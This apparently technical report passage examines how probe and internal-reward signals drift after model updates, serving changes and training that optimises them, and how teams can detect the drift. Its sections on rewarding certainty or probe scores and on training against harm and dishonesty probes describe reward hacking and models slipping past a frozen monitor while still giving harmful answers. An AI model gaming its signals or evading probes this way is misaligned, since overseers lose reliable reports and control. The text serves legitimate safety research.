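Across all comparisons, 2.76% of verdicts changed at the twentieth generated token, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. The changes were almost evenly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and AUROC moved by at most 0.0005.

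Almost all of the instability in the probes' verdicts came from differences in the generated text. At the twentieth token, 0.15% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced the same tokens at every recorded position, compared with 12.9% where the tokens had diverged. The probes were about as accurate on diverged text as on matching text, so the different words had not made classification harder.

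If a success probe's prediction changes after the model's outputs diverge, the change may be correct, because two different patches for the same fault can have different outcomes. The sentiment of a film review, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the model writes after it. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts will have different outcomes half the time, and a good probe should score them differently in those cases. The team therefore has to grade both attempts before it can call the disagreement an error.

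A serving change can alter outcomes by changing the text a model generates, even if the probe's reading of a given text stays stable. At the end of the prompt, changing the batch size in bf16 altered 0.14% of the probes' verdicts but 2.1% of the first tokens the models generated. A model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and near-ties are common. About a quarter of the runs had diverged by the twentieth token, and if divergence continued at that pace, about 94% of 200-token answers would differ. Randomly sampled answers can diverge too, because a slight shift in the probabilities can change which token a given random number selects.

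A model's attempts can change without changing its success rate. If rounding leads to a different attempt of the same quality, individual outcomes change but the average stays about the same. However, Khatri cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which batch size, precision and the number and type of GPUs affected the accuracy of reasoning models as well as their outputs. A team should therefore check the success rate with fresh attempts after such a change.

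The team can check whether a serving change affects the probe itself by replaying stored attempts in both configurations and comparing the scores. For live use, Khatri suggests running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before applying the probe. The team could also use GPU software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab has published such software, and serving systems have begun to adopt it. This removes the effect of batch size, but changes in numerical precision can still alter the text.

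### Quantization and merged adapters

Quantization rounds the weights once, so the rounding errors are the same for every request and can shift scores in a consistent direction. In Duan's benchmark of safety probes, however, the median AUROC loss under quantization was only 0.002 to 0.006.

Anchored probes may reduce even this loss. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on two Qwen2.5 models and found that anchored probes combining all layers withstood quantization better than standard probes or single-layer anchored probes. One reason may be that an anchored probe uses only relative positions, and the angles between hidden states stay the same if a change rotates them all in the same way. The team must rerun the anchor examples through the quantized model, but this requires no labels. Bakker and Louizos did not test quantization with their success probes.

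A probe can remain accurate after an update even if the model's outcomes change. *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), an anonymous submission cited by Shire and Kim, found that a harmful-prompt probe could keep its AUROC on a compressed model, but this did not show that the model still refused harmful requests. Similarly, a success signal could become too optimistic if a quantized model solved fewer tasks, and only new attempts by that model would reveal the change.

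Engineers can also change how they serve a fine-tuned model by merging its adapter into the main weights. In Duan's tests, merging made almost no difference to the AUROC of safety probes. But in the refusal case described above, Fan and colleagues found that merging cut the increase in surprise on the words before the secret from 0.0297 to 0.0014, so most of the apparent drift depended on how the software applied the adapter. Signals based on token probabilities therefore need their own test after such a change, even if a hidden-state probe has passed.

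### Prompt templates

A prompt template is the text that the serving software places around a user's request, such as a system message and the markers between turns. Changing the template changes the tokens the model processes, so every hidden state after the change can shift in a similar direction. If they do, the mean of $\delta$ in the formula above is no longer close to zero, and the share of accepted attempts can change a lot.

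In three of the updates Shire and Kim studied, the template changed along with the weights. The table shows the false-positive rate after each update divided by the rate before it, for probes that average over the user's words and probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt.

| Update | Change in the prompt | Average over user's words | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | Adds a default system message | 2.25 | 0.50 |
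| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 2.5 | Changes the default system message | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | Plain text to chat template | 5.87 | 0.53 |

For the Llama update, one probe raised more than twice as many false alarms as before, and the other raised half as many. The same three results changed category at the last token in the previous section, which suggests that the template was partly responsible, although the layer also differed.

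Some signals may be less sensitive to wording. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the prompt for multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of anchored probes transferred from another model changed by about 0.01, while the AUROC of probes trained on the same model fell more. These probes predicted which option was correct, not whether the model would choose it.

### Separating a template change from a weight change

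Suppose that a team installs new weights and a new template on the same day, and the share of failing patches that it accepts rises from 12% to 35%. To find the cause, the team also has to test the old weights with the new template and the new weights with the old template. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 12% | 20% |
| New weights | 15% | 35% |

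The template appears to add 8 percentage points and the weights 15 if the team changes the template first, but 20 and 3 if it changes the weights first. Both orders are valid, and they give different results because the two changes together add 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. No rule can assign those 12 points to one of the changes. From the 12% and the 35% alone, the team could not tell whether the template, the weights or the combination caused the increase.

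When several things are due to change, a sensible order starts with those that are cheapest to test:

1. Repeat the old setup unchanged, to measure the ordinary variation between runs.
2. Replace the probe, using stored hidden states and outcomes.
3. Change the precision, batch size and hardware one at a time. Replay stored text to check the signal, then make fresh attempts to check outcomes.
4. Quantize the old weights, if the new version will run in quantized form.
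5. Apply the new template to the old weights and make fresh attempts.
6. Install the new weights.

Each step keeps the changes from the steps before it, so the separate effects add up to the total. If the template and the weights both have large effects, the team should also test the new weights with the old template to see how much the result depends on the order of the steps.

Some combinations are hard to interpret. For example, a base model has had no training on chat templates, so its results with one may provide little information about a model trained on them. In that case, the team can still measure the combined change and decide whether to release the new version, but should not attribute the change to the weights alone.

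## When training optimises the signal itself

Some training methods reward a model for producing a high internal signal, usually because verified outcomes are expensive or unavailable. Drift is then the expected result rather than a side effect. For a signal $S$ on a probability scale and an outcome $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathbb{E}[S - Y],$$

so the mean signal is the success rate plus the average overstatement. If training raises the mean signal from 0.5 to 0.7, the model may now succeed 70% of the time, or it may still succeed 50% of the time with a signal that is 0.2 too high. The reward is the same in both cases.

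### The argument from optimisation pressure

The argument that drift will follow has four premises:

1. Training can change the signal without changing outcomes, because the signal depends on hidden states or token probabilities, and these depend on the weights.
2. The signal is imperfect, so some failing attempts have a high signal, or would have one if the model made them.
3. The reward does not distinguish these failures from successes, so training makes both more likely.
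4. Nothing else in the training makes the high-signal failures less likely.

If all four are true, enough training will make the signal overstate success. The failures in the second premise can be very rare at the start. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* with a toy model that writes one of three first words, B, C or W, of which only C is correct. Ignoring a part that all responses share, the certainty scores of B, C and W are 0, 1 and 2. Training with certainty as the reward multiplies each word's initial probability by $e^{\theta d}$, where $d$ is its score and $\theta$ grows as training continues, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

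| Training so far, $\theta$ | B (wrong, score 0) | C (right, score 1) | W (wrong, score 2) | AUROC of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% | 0.03 |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 4% | 95% | under 0.01 |

At the start, certainty separates correct responses from wrong ones almost perfectly, because nearly all the wrong responses are B. Training first replaces B with C, and accuracy more than doubles. It then replaces C with W, and accuracy falls towards zero while certainty continues to rise.

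In this model, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between signal and outcome:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}{d\theta} = \text{Cov}(S, Y).$$

Accuracy therefore peaks when the covariance reaches zero. If a team stopped training at the most accurate checkpoint, the signal would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they greatly simplified the training process. Their proof shows that early gains can turn into collapse, not that they always will.

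The argument fails for short training runs. In the code-reasoning experiments of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarding a model for low entropy in its next-token probabilities raised accuracy to 16.6% after 30 steps, while training on test results reached 15.4% at step 100.

It can also fail if the training keeps the model close to its starting point, usually with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities have moved. In the same study, a weak KL penalty slowed the damage from a self-certainty reward without preventing it. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was 13.0% at step 80. Without it, accuracy ended at 9.3%, but that was at step 200, so comparing the two final figures overstates the benefit.

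The fourth premise no longer holds if training also rewards verified outcomes. If the reward is the product of the signal and the outcome, a failed attempt gets zero reward no matter how high its signal is. The success rate should then not collapse, but the signal may still drift because training can raise it on every attempt, including failed ones.

Researchers studied the same problem earlier in reward models, separate models trained to predict human preferences. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) on over-optimised reward models and describes the failure of internal rewards as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An internal signal is arguably more exposed to this problem than a separate reward model, because training changes the network that produces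 it.

### Rewarding self-certainty

The Intuitor method uses self-certainty, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, as its only reward. The experiments below mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Lu and colleagues used Intuitor to train three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on problems from the MATH benchmark. All three improved at first and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B, mean self-certainty, the training reward, rose from 55.03 at step 30 to 61.54 at step 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as its certainty rose, so a team tracking only the reward would have missed both failures.

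In one example, the model had to find the divisors of 284. It computed 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors but left out 142. The mean self-certainty was 93.74 at the best checkpoint and 101.60 at the last one. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, which raises certainty whether or not the answer is right.

Two changes to the method did not prevent the collapse on Qwen3-1.7B. When the researchers gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses in each group and 0 to the rest, accuracy peaked at 75.89% and ended at 6.14%. When they randomly discarded 40% of the responses, accuracy ended at 15.14%. The exact size of the certainty scores therefore can't be the main cause. The researchers' method, which rewards a response only if it is more certain than most others across many parts of its certainty ranking, held up much better.

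### Comparing certainty with test results as the reward

The code-reasoning study has the more informative design for measuring drift because it includes a control. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the same 6,753 programming problems in separate runs, one rewarded by test results and four by certainty measures, including self-certainty.

| After 100 steps | Test results as reward | Certainty measures as reward |
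|---|---|---|
| Mean self-certainty (23.8 early in training) | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Response length in tokens (about 7,300 early in training) | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |

Since self-certainty hardly changed when the reward was test results, reinforcement learning in general does not explain the rise. The reward does.

At step 105, the researchers generated eight solutions to each problem and compared the certainty of right and wrong solutions. Training on certainty had raised the scores of both. The researchers measured the separation between right and wrong solutions with the rank-biserial correlation, a rescaled AUROC ($r = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$). For all four certainty measures, the correlation was weaker in the model trained on self-certainty than in the one trained on test results.

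The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to uniform inflation of the scores, but a uniform rise would leave the ranking intact, as in Case A. The two groups of scores must also overlap more than before, so the signal's level and ranking both drifted. Part of the overlap may reflect differences in the solutions each model writes.

Switching to training on test results restored accuracy in only some of the models. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, another 40 steps on test results brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as training on test results from the start. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. A model trained for 105 steps on token entropy recovered to 14.8%, so how long a model can train on an internal signal and still recover depends on the signal.

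### Combining two internal rewards

Joarder and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by rewarding both self-certainty and agreement, the share of sampled responses that give the same final answer. They rescaled each signal separately before adding them, because otherwise self-certainty dominates the updates. They also added a penalty called KL-Cov, which limits changes on the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of variety in the model's output.

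Each signal caused a different failure when it was the only reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With self-certainty, responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. With agreement, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. The model was writing long responses that mostly gave the same wrong answer. Rewarding both signals without KL-Cov delayed the collapse, but accuracy still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

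The full method lasted to the end of every run. The table shows final GSM8K accuracy as a percentage of each run's peak.

| Model and training steps | Verified answers | Self-certainty only | Both signals with KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 340 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 340 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 240 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 200 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 97.8 |

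Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers claim only resistance to collapse over these training lengths. The results are good evidence that the models can still solve problems. They don't establish that self-certainty or agreement still predicts which answers are right, because a model can keep its accuracy while both signals rise on its mistakes. A team also can't use one of the two signals to check the other. In the run that rewarded only agreement, agreement would have been very high even when accuracy was zero.

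### Rewarding a success probe

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, is the most direct test of a success probe as a reward. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly.

The model was first trained for 100 steps on verified outcomes. A linear probe for success, fitted at the end of the model's reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.904 before this training, and a refitted one had 0.980 afterwards. Probes fitted on either checkpoint had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the other, so training on outcomes did not make the probe stale, at least on this narrow task. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

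When the same probe supplied the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points from the outcome-trained checkpoint and by 22 from the earlier one. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that the model learned to imitate stylistic features that had accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. Choosing the best of 16 attempts also favours a high signal, but only among attempts the model already makes, whereas training can create new ones.

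The researchers also added the probe's direction to the model's hidden states as it wrote. Before the model was trained with the probe as its reward, this affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After training, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random direction did. A second direction, which also correlated with correctness but was almost perpendicular to the first, still had no clear effect. This suggests that training specifically changed the role of the rewarded direction. The result needs replication, because the first steering test used only 97 partial responses and the researchers did not repeat the reward experiment on their larger model.

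Multiplying the probe's score by the verified result avoided the collapse. The checking program gave 1 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so the reward for a wrong answer could never exceed 0.1. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with verified outcomes alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Training against probes for harm and dishonesty

Developers can also train a model to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, not success. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which rarely refuses, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. At each of 50 steps, the model answered harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe scored the hidden state at every token of the answers. Training then pushed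 the scores below a fixed limit, while a KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- **Frozen:** the probe stays as it was before training.
- **Continuously updated:** after each step, the probe trains further on the new hidden states, starting from its current weights.
- **Retrained:** after each step, they discard the probe and fit a new one from scratch.

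The table gives results for training against a single linear probe. The last two columns show the best-layer AUROC of a fresh probe fitted after training.

| Probe during training | Rotation from the original | Harmful answers | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | None | Remain common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Up to about 90° | Much less common | 0.87 | 0.90 |
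| Retrained | Up to about 90° | Much less common | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero, meaning the probe's scores no longer incurred a penalty. But a standard measure of harmful compliance (from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The probe's scores had fallen for both harmful and harmless answers, until the harmful ones were also on the safe side of the threshold, though the two groups were still separate. Shire and Kim found the same threshold failure after ordinary updates, but here the training produced it directly.

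An updated probe tracks the hidden states as they change. Once its direction is at 90 degrees to the original, the two have nothing in common, so scores from the first and last days of training are not comparable. A chart of the updated probe's score over the run would show a different measure at every point.

In the dishonesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Fresh probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training.

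### Does monitoring survive?

Some safety researchers argue that developers should never train on interpretability signals, because the model may learn to hide from the tools that auditors need. The study disputes this as a general rule. Its updated probes improved behaviour, and a new linear probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards, so it concludes that training on a model's internals need not prevent later monitoring.

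The evidence shows only that the trained model's hidden states still separate harmful text from harmless text when the model reads it. These tests were replay comparisons, in which fresh probes classified text that the trained model had not written. The main tests used stored texts from public datasets, and a further test used prompts from the fine-tuning data with answers written by the original model. None of them tested whether a probe would catch the harmful answers that the trained model still writes, which is harder because those answers survived training against a probe.

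The dishonesty result is also weaker on MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty. Fresh probes there had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

A low harmfulness score does not always mean a good answer, either. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. They often reinterpreted the request, as when the Llama model was asked how to make a bomb and gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. In one harmless dessert recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it could equally be a false alarm triggered by the word.

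The training was short and included a KL penalty, two of the conditions under which the argument from optimisation pressure is weakest. The researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

### What can validate such an update

A high signal is evidence of success only to the extent that successes are more likely than failures to have one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{high } S)}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{high } S)} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} \times \frac{P(\text{high } S \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{high } S \mid \text{failure})}.$$

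In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 48% of successes and 12% of failures scored above the threshold, a ratio of 4, and 80% of accepted patches worked. Suppose that training on the signal raises the scores of both groups so that 90% of each is above the threshold, while the overall success rate stays at 50%. The ratio is now 1, and only half of the accepted patches work. The team could not detect this change from the signal alone, because they would see only the rise that the training was meant to produce.

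The team cannot validate an update with a signal that was part of the training objective. The team has to use both verified outcomes and a readout that played no part in the training.

The rule also covers signals that were used only to select the training data. If the team in the example fine-tunes the model on the 300 accepted patches, the training data will include the 60 failures that the signal overrated but none of the 440 that it rated lower. The model will therefore learn from exactly the failures that the signal misses. For the same reason, the rule applies to Yu and colleagues' work, which used probe scores to choose training examples for tool calls.

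Yeung and Ramaswamy's project suggests that selecting training attempts by probe score can change a model's style more than its accuracy. After training on the four highest-scoring attempts out of every eight, the model wrote an average of 0.91 answers per attempt, down from 1.83. Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which was not significant.

Before training begins, the team should therefore set aside:

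- tasks that the training will not use, with a verifier that supplies none of its rewards
- a second readout, such as a probe with different training data at another layer, that will not influence the reward, the data or the choice of checkpoint
- enough computing power for a control run of the same length that rewards verified outcomes, to separate the effect of the signal from that of reinforcement learning in general.

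The separate verifier matters even if the training rewarded only verified outcomes, because models can learn to write wrong patches that a particular test suite accepts. Tests that the training never used are less vulnerable to this.

Under the rule, the team can keep using the signal only after fresh attempts show that it still matches verified outcomes within the materiality margin. The team needs to show this again after every further round of training on the signal.

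### Is a freshly fitted probe independent enough?

A fresh probe is partly independent of the training, which never adjusted the model to satisfy that probe's weights. If it is fitted to the candidate's own outcomes, it also does not use the old threshold. In the frozen regime, the original probe flagged nothing, while a fresh one separated harmful from harmless text as well as before. Training on the probe also left Yeung and Ramaswamy's perpendicular direction almost unaffected, which suggests that a different readout can avoid the damage.

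But the fresh probes' AUROCs were almost the same whether or not training had improved the model's behaviour. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.90 in all three regimes, even though the model trained against a frozen probe still complied with many harmful requests. A high AUROC from a fresh probe therefore shows that the information is still in the hidden states, but not whether the update worked or the signal in use is still valid.

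In the retrained regime, every training step used a newly fitted probe, so another probe made by the same recipe isn't held out, even if it is new, because it is very close to what the training optimised against. Some of the later layers did become harder to monitor in this regime. A more independent check would use a different type of probe, other layers and other data. The same problem arises if a team fits a fresh probe at every checkpoint and releases the checkpoint with the best result, because the probes have then helped to select the model.

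To fit a fresh probe for a success signal, a team needs verified outcomes, which already show how often the candidate succeeds. These outcomes, rather than the probe, validate the update. The probe can replace the old signal once it has passed a test on further held-out tasks.

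## Monitoring after release, when outcomes arrive late or not at all

Before a release, a team works with a fixed set of graded tasks. Afterward, users bring new tasks every day, and the team may not learn whether a patch worked until a week later, if at all. The model's internal reward signal is available immediately for every attempt, but monitoring these signals alone reveals only some kinds of drift.

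### What signals can show without outcomes

Suppose that two candidates produce exactly the same signals but succeed at different rates. Any rule that reads only signals and decides whether to raise an alarm must treat them alike, so

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{candidate 1}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{candidate 2}).$$

If candidate 1 has kept the predecessor's relation between signal and outcome and candidate 2 has not, then the left side is the rule's false-alarm rate and the right side is its detection rate. A rule with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects this drift 5% of the time, no better than raising alarms at random. Cases B and C from the earlier example are drifts of this kind because their signals are identical to the predecessor's.

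The same argument limits corrections. A formula that estimates the success rate from the signals alone must give the same estimate for the predecessor, which succeeds 50% of the time, and for Case B, which succeeds 70% of the time, so the estimate is wrong by at least 10 percentage points for at least one of them.

A team can estimate the success rate from the mean signal by assuming label shift, in which the success rate changes but the distribution of signals among successes and among failures does not. The predecessor's mean signal was 0.608 on successes and 0.392 on failures, so under label shift a success rate of $p$ would produce a mean signal of $0.392 + 0.216p$, and the team could solve for $p$. But the assumption may be false. In Case B the mean signal is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 50%, 20 points below the true rate.

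*Have I Seen Enough?* describes a practical failure of such methods on new data rather than after an update. On one new benchmark, its probe for whether a model had seen enough of a video was right 13.8% of the time at the old threshold and 86.8% at a threshold chosen for that benchmark. The researchers needed labels to fix this, and a label-shift estimator could not fix it because it takes as input the share of positive predictions at the old threshold, which had already failed.

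These limits apply to rules that use only signals. A rule that also uses the patches may do better, but it functions as a verifier to the extent that it can distinguish working patches from broken ones.

If the distribution of signals changes while the tasks stay the same, the joint distribution of signals and outcomes has changed too, which is drift by definition. In Case A, the share of patches above the threshold rises from 30% to 70%, and a team would notice this within the first hundred attempts without grading any. But an unchanged distribution of signals is not evidence that their relation to outcomes has stayed the same.

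### Stored prompts with known labels

Shire and Kim designed a check for harmful-prompt probes that needs no new labels. A team runs its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If these were $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and are $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ afterwards, the estimated change in the false-positive rate at the threshold $T$ is

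$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, if an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation and the spread by 10%, an estimated rate of 1% becomes 4.8% and the check raises an alarm.

Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half.

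| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Drop in AUROC, by Duan's limits | 1.9% | 100% |

The direct count is simpler than the formula and about as good. It is imperfect, probably because so few stored prompts exceed the threshold before an update that chance strongly affects the count.

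The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. With 1,000 prompts in each group, a gap of about 6 percentage points anywhere is significant at the usual 5% level. A shift among mid-range scores can produce such a gap without pushing any prompt over the threshold, which helps explain the many false alarms. If 10% of a team's updates cause damage and the rates in the table apply, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% of the general test's.

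The estimated-rate check did less well on some updates. When Qwen2.5-7B was turned into an assistant, the check found on average only one of roughly three damaged layers. On Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models, it flagged 95.9% of damaged combinations and cleared 98.8% of the others, but one training set contained some of the evaluation prompts. When Shire and Kim removed those prompts, the share cleared among the safety-trained models fell from 98.7% to 78.4%, and they do not know why.

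Hidden-state similarity was a poor guide to damage in other updates besides the Llama one described earlier. The measure, centred kernel alignment, never fell below 0.855 at any layer in the first group of updates, or below 0.918 in the Mistral conversion. It subtracts each model's mean hidden state before comparing the models, so it cannot detect a shift that all prompts share, even though such a shift is enough to make a threshold fail.

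The estimated-rate check relies on the stored prompts staying harmless whichever model reads them. For a success signal, the team has no ready-made group of known failures and has to grade the candidate's attempts to find them.

The nearest substitute might be a set of impossible tasks, such as requests for code that must pass two contradictory tests. Every attempt would fail, so the team could count how many the signal scores as successes without grading anything. But impossible tasks may be much easier for the signal to detect than ordinary bugs, so a good result would be weak evidence that it catches the failures that matter.

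### Repeated looks at graded outcomes

A team that does receive outcomes can test directly whether the relation between reward signals and outcomes has changed, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. The tests used for a release decision are designed for a single look at a sample of fixed size. If the relation never changes and the team tests ten separate monthly samples at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

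Adding each month's data to the earlier data reduces the problem, because successive tests then share most of their observations. Ebrahim simulated this kind of test for medical risk models. For each of ten risk groups, the software stores cumulative totals of patients, observed events, expected events and variance, so it can repeat the test without going back to old records. Testing ten times at the 5% level produced a false alarm in 21% of simulations. Testing at the 0.5% level each time reduced this to 3.0%.

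Accumulating data can make recent drift harder to detect. If a signal is accurate for 9,000 attempts and then overstates success by 0.2 for the next 1,000, the average error over all 10,000 is only 0.02. Ebrahim recommends restarting the totals each month or quarter, but the tests then use separate data, and the team must set a stricter significance level for each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate down.

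### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence of a change after every outcome, so it doesn't need fixed periods. It discards the accumulated evidence whenever the total points towards no change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method from quality control to probability predictions. The adapted method needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so it works for any signal that a team can read as a probability.

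1. Make sure that the signal is calibrated at the start, and correct it with separate data if it is not.
2. Choose a departure that would matter. The researchers describe departures by
$$g(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$
where $p$ is the signal and $g(p)$ is the success rate after the change. Setting $\delta = 1/2$ halves the odds of success, and setting $\gamma = 1/2$ moves all success rates towards 50%.
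3. After each outcome, calculate how much better the departure explains it than the signal does: $W = \ln(g(p)/p)$ for a success and $W = \ln\bigl((1-g(p))/(1-p)\bigr)$ for a failure.
4. Add $W$ to the running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds the control limit.

If a patch has a signal of 0.8 and the chart is set to detect a halving of the odds, $g(p)$ is 0.67. A success lowers the total by 0.18 and a failure raises it by 0.51. If 80% of such patches work, the total falls by an average of 0.04 per patch and stays near zero. If only 67% work, it rises by an average of 0.05 per patch until it crosses the limit.

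To set the control limit at each step, a computer simulates thousands of outcomes on the assumption that the signal is right, updates a simulated total for each, and sets the limit so that a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the totals exceeds it. Only totals that did not exceed the limit carry over to the next step. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about $\alpha$ at every step, even if task difficulty varies.

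With $\alpha = 0.005$ and no drift, the average time to a false alarm in the researchers' simulations was between 205 and 234 steps, close to the intended 200. When they doubled or halved the odds, or made the predictions too extreme or too cautious, the charts took 28 to 43 outcomes on average to detect the change. Delays varied a lot; with halved odds, the average was 38 outcomes, but a tenth of the runs took 76 or more. Each chart was designed to detect exactly the change that occurred, and a team could not count on such a match.

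The choice of departure matters because a chart designed to detect one kind of drift can miss another. The table gives the average change in the total per graded attempt for the predecessor and the three cases in the earlier example. If the average change is positive, the total rises steadily towards an alarm.

| Departure that the chart looks for | Predecessor | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
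| Odds of success halved ($\delta = 1/2$) | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Odds of success doubled ($\delta = 2$) | −0.05 | −0.11 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Signal too extreme ($\gamma = 1/2$) | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Signal too cautious ($\gamma = 2$) | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.32 |

In Case C, where the signal carries no information, the charts for halved and doubled odds behave on average exactly as they do without drift. Only the chart for an extreme signal rises. A team that does not know what kind of drift to expect should run several charts, with a smaller $\alpha$ for each to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same.

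Franck and colleagues saw the same pattern with real images. They trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes, and corrected its calibration on similarly restricted data. From image 3,501 onwards, half of the monitored images showed birds or aeroplanes. A chart for overly extreme predictions, with $\alpha$ set to 1 in 100,000, raised an alarm at image 3,533. A chart for doubled odds also detected the change, but the other two missed it. The network never changed, so a team that had released an update at image 3,500 could have wrongly blamed the update.

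### PITMonitor

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduced PITMonitor, which limits the chance of ever raising one. At the 5% level, PITMonitor raises an alarm on at most 5% of stable streams, however long the monitoring continues. This property is called anytime validity.

1. Convert each outcome into its position $U$ in the predicted distribution, a step called the probability integral transform (PIT). An outcome that exceeds 90% of the values the model considered likely has $U = 0.9$.
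2. Rank the new $U$ among all the values so far and divide by their number, with a small random adjustment. If nothing has changed, the result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on where the next result will fall, using a histogram of past results. The payoff on a stake of 1 is the histogram's density at the new result, which averages 1 if nothing has changed.
4. Reinvest the winnings at every step. Because the time of the change is unknown, divide the initial stake among all possible starting times, with a share of $1/(t(t+1))$ for time $t$.
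5. Raise an alarm if the total winnings reach 20 times the initial stake.

The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, a result about fair games. If a gambler starts with 1 dollar, cannot go into debt and has no advantage, their chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated streams of numerical predictions, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The method raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the remaining streams. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the inputs and spread.

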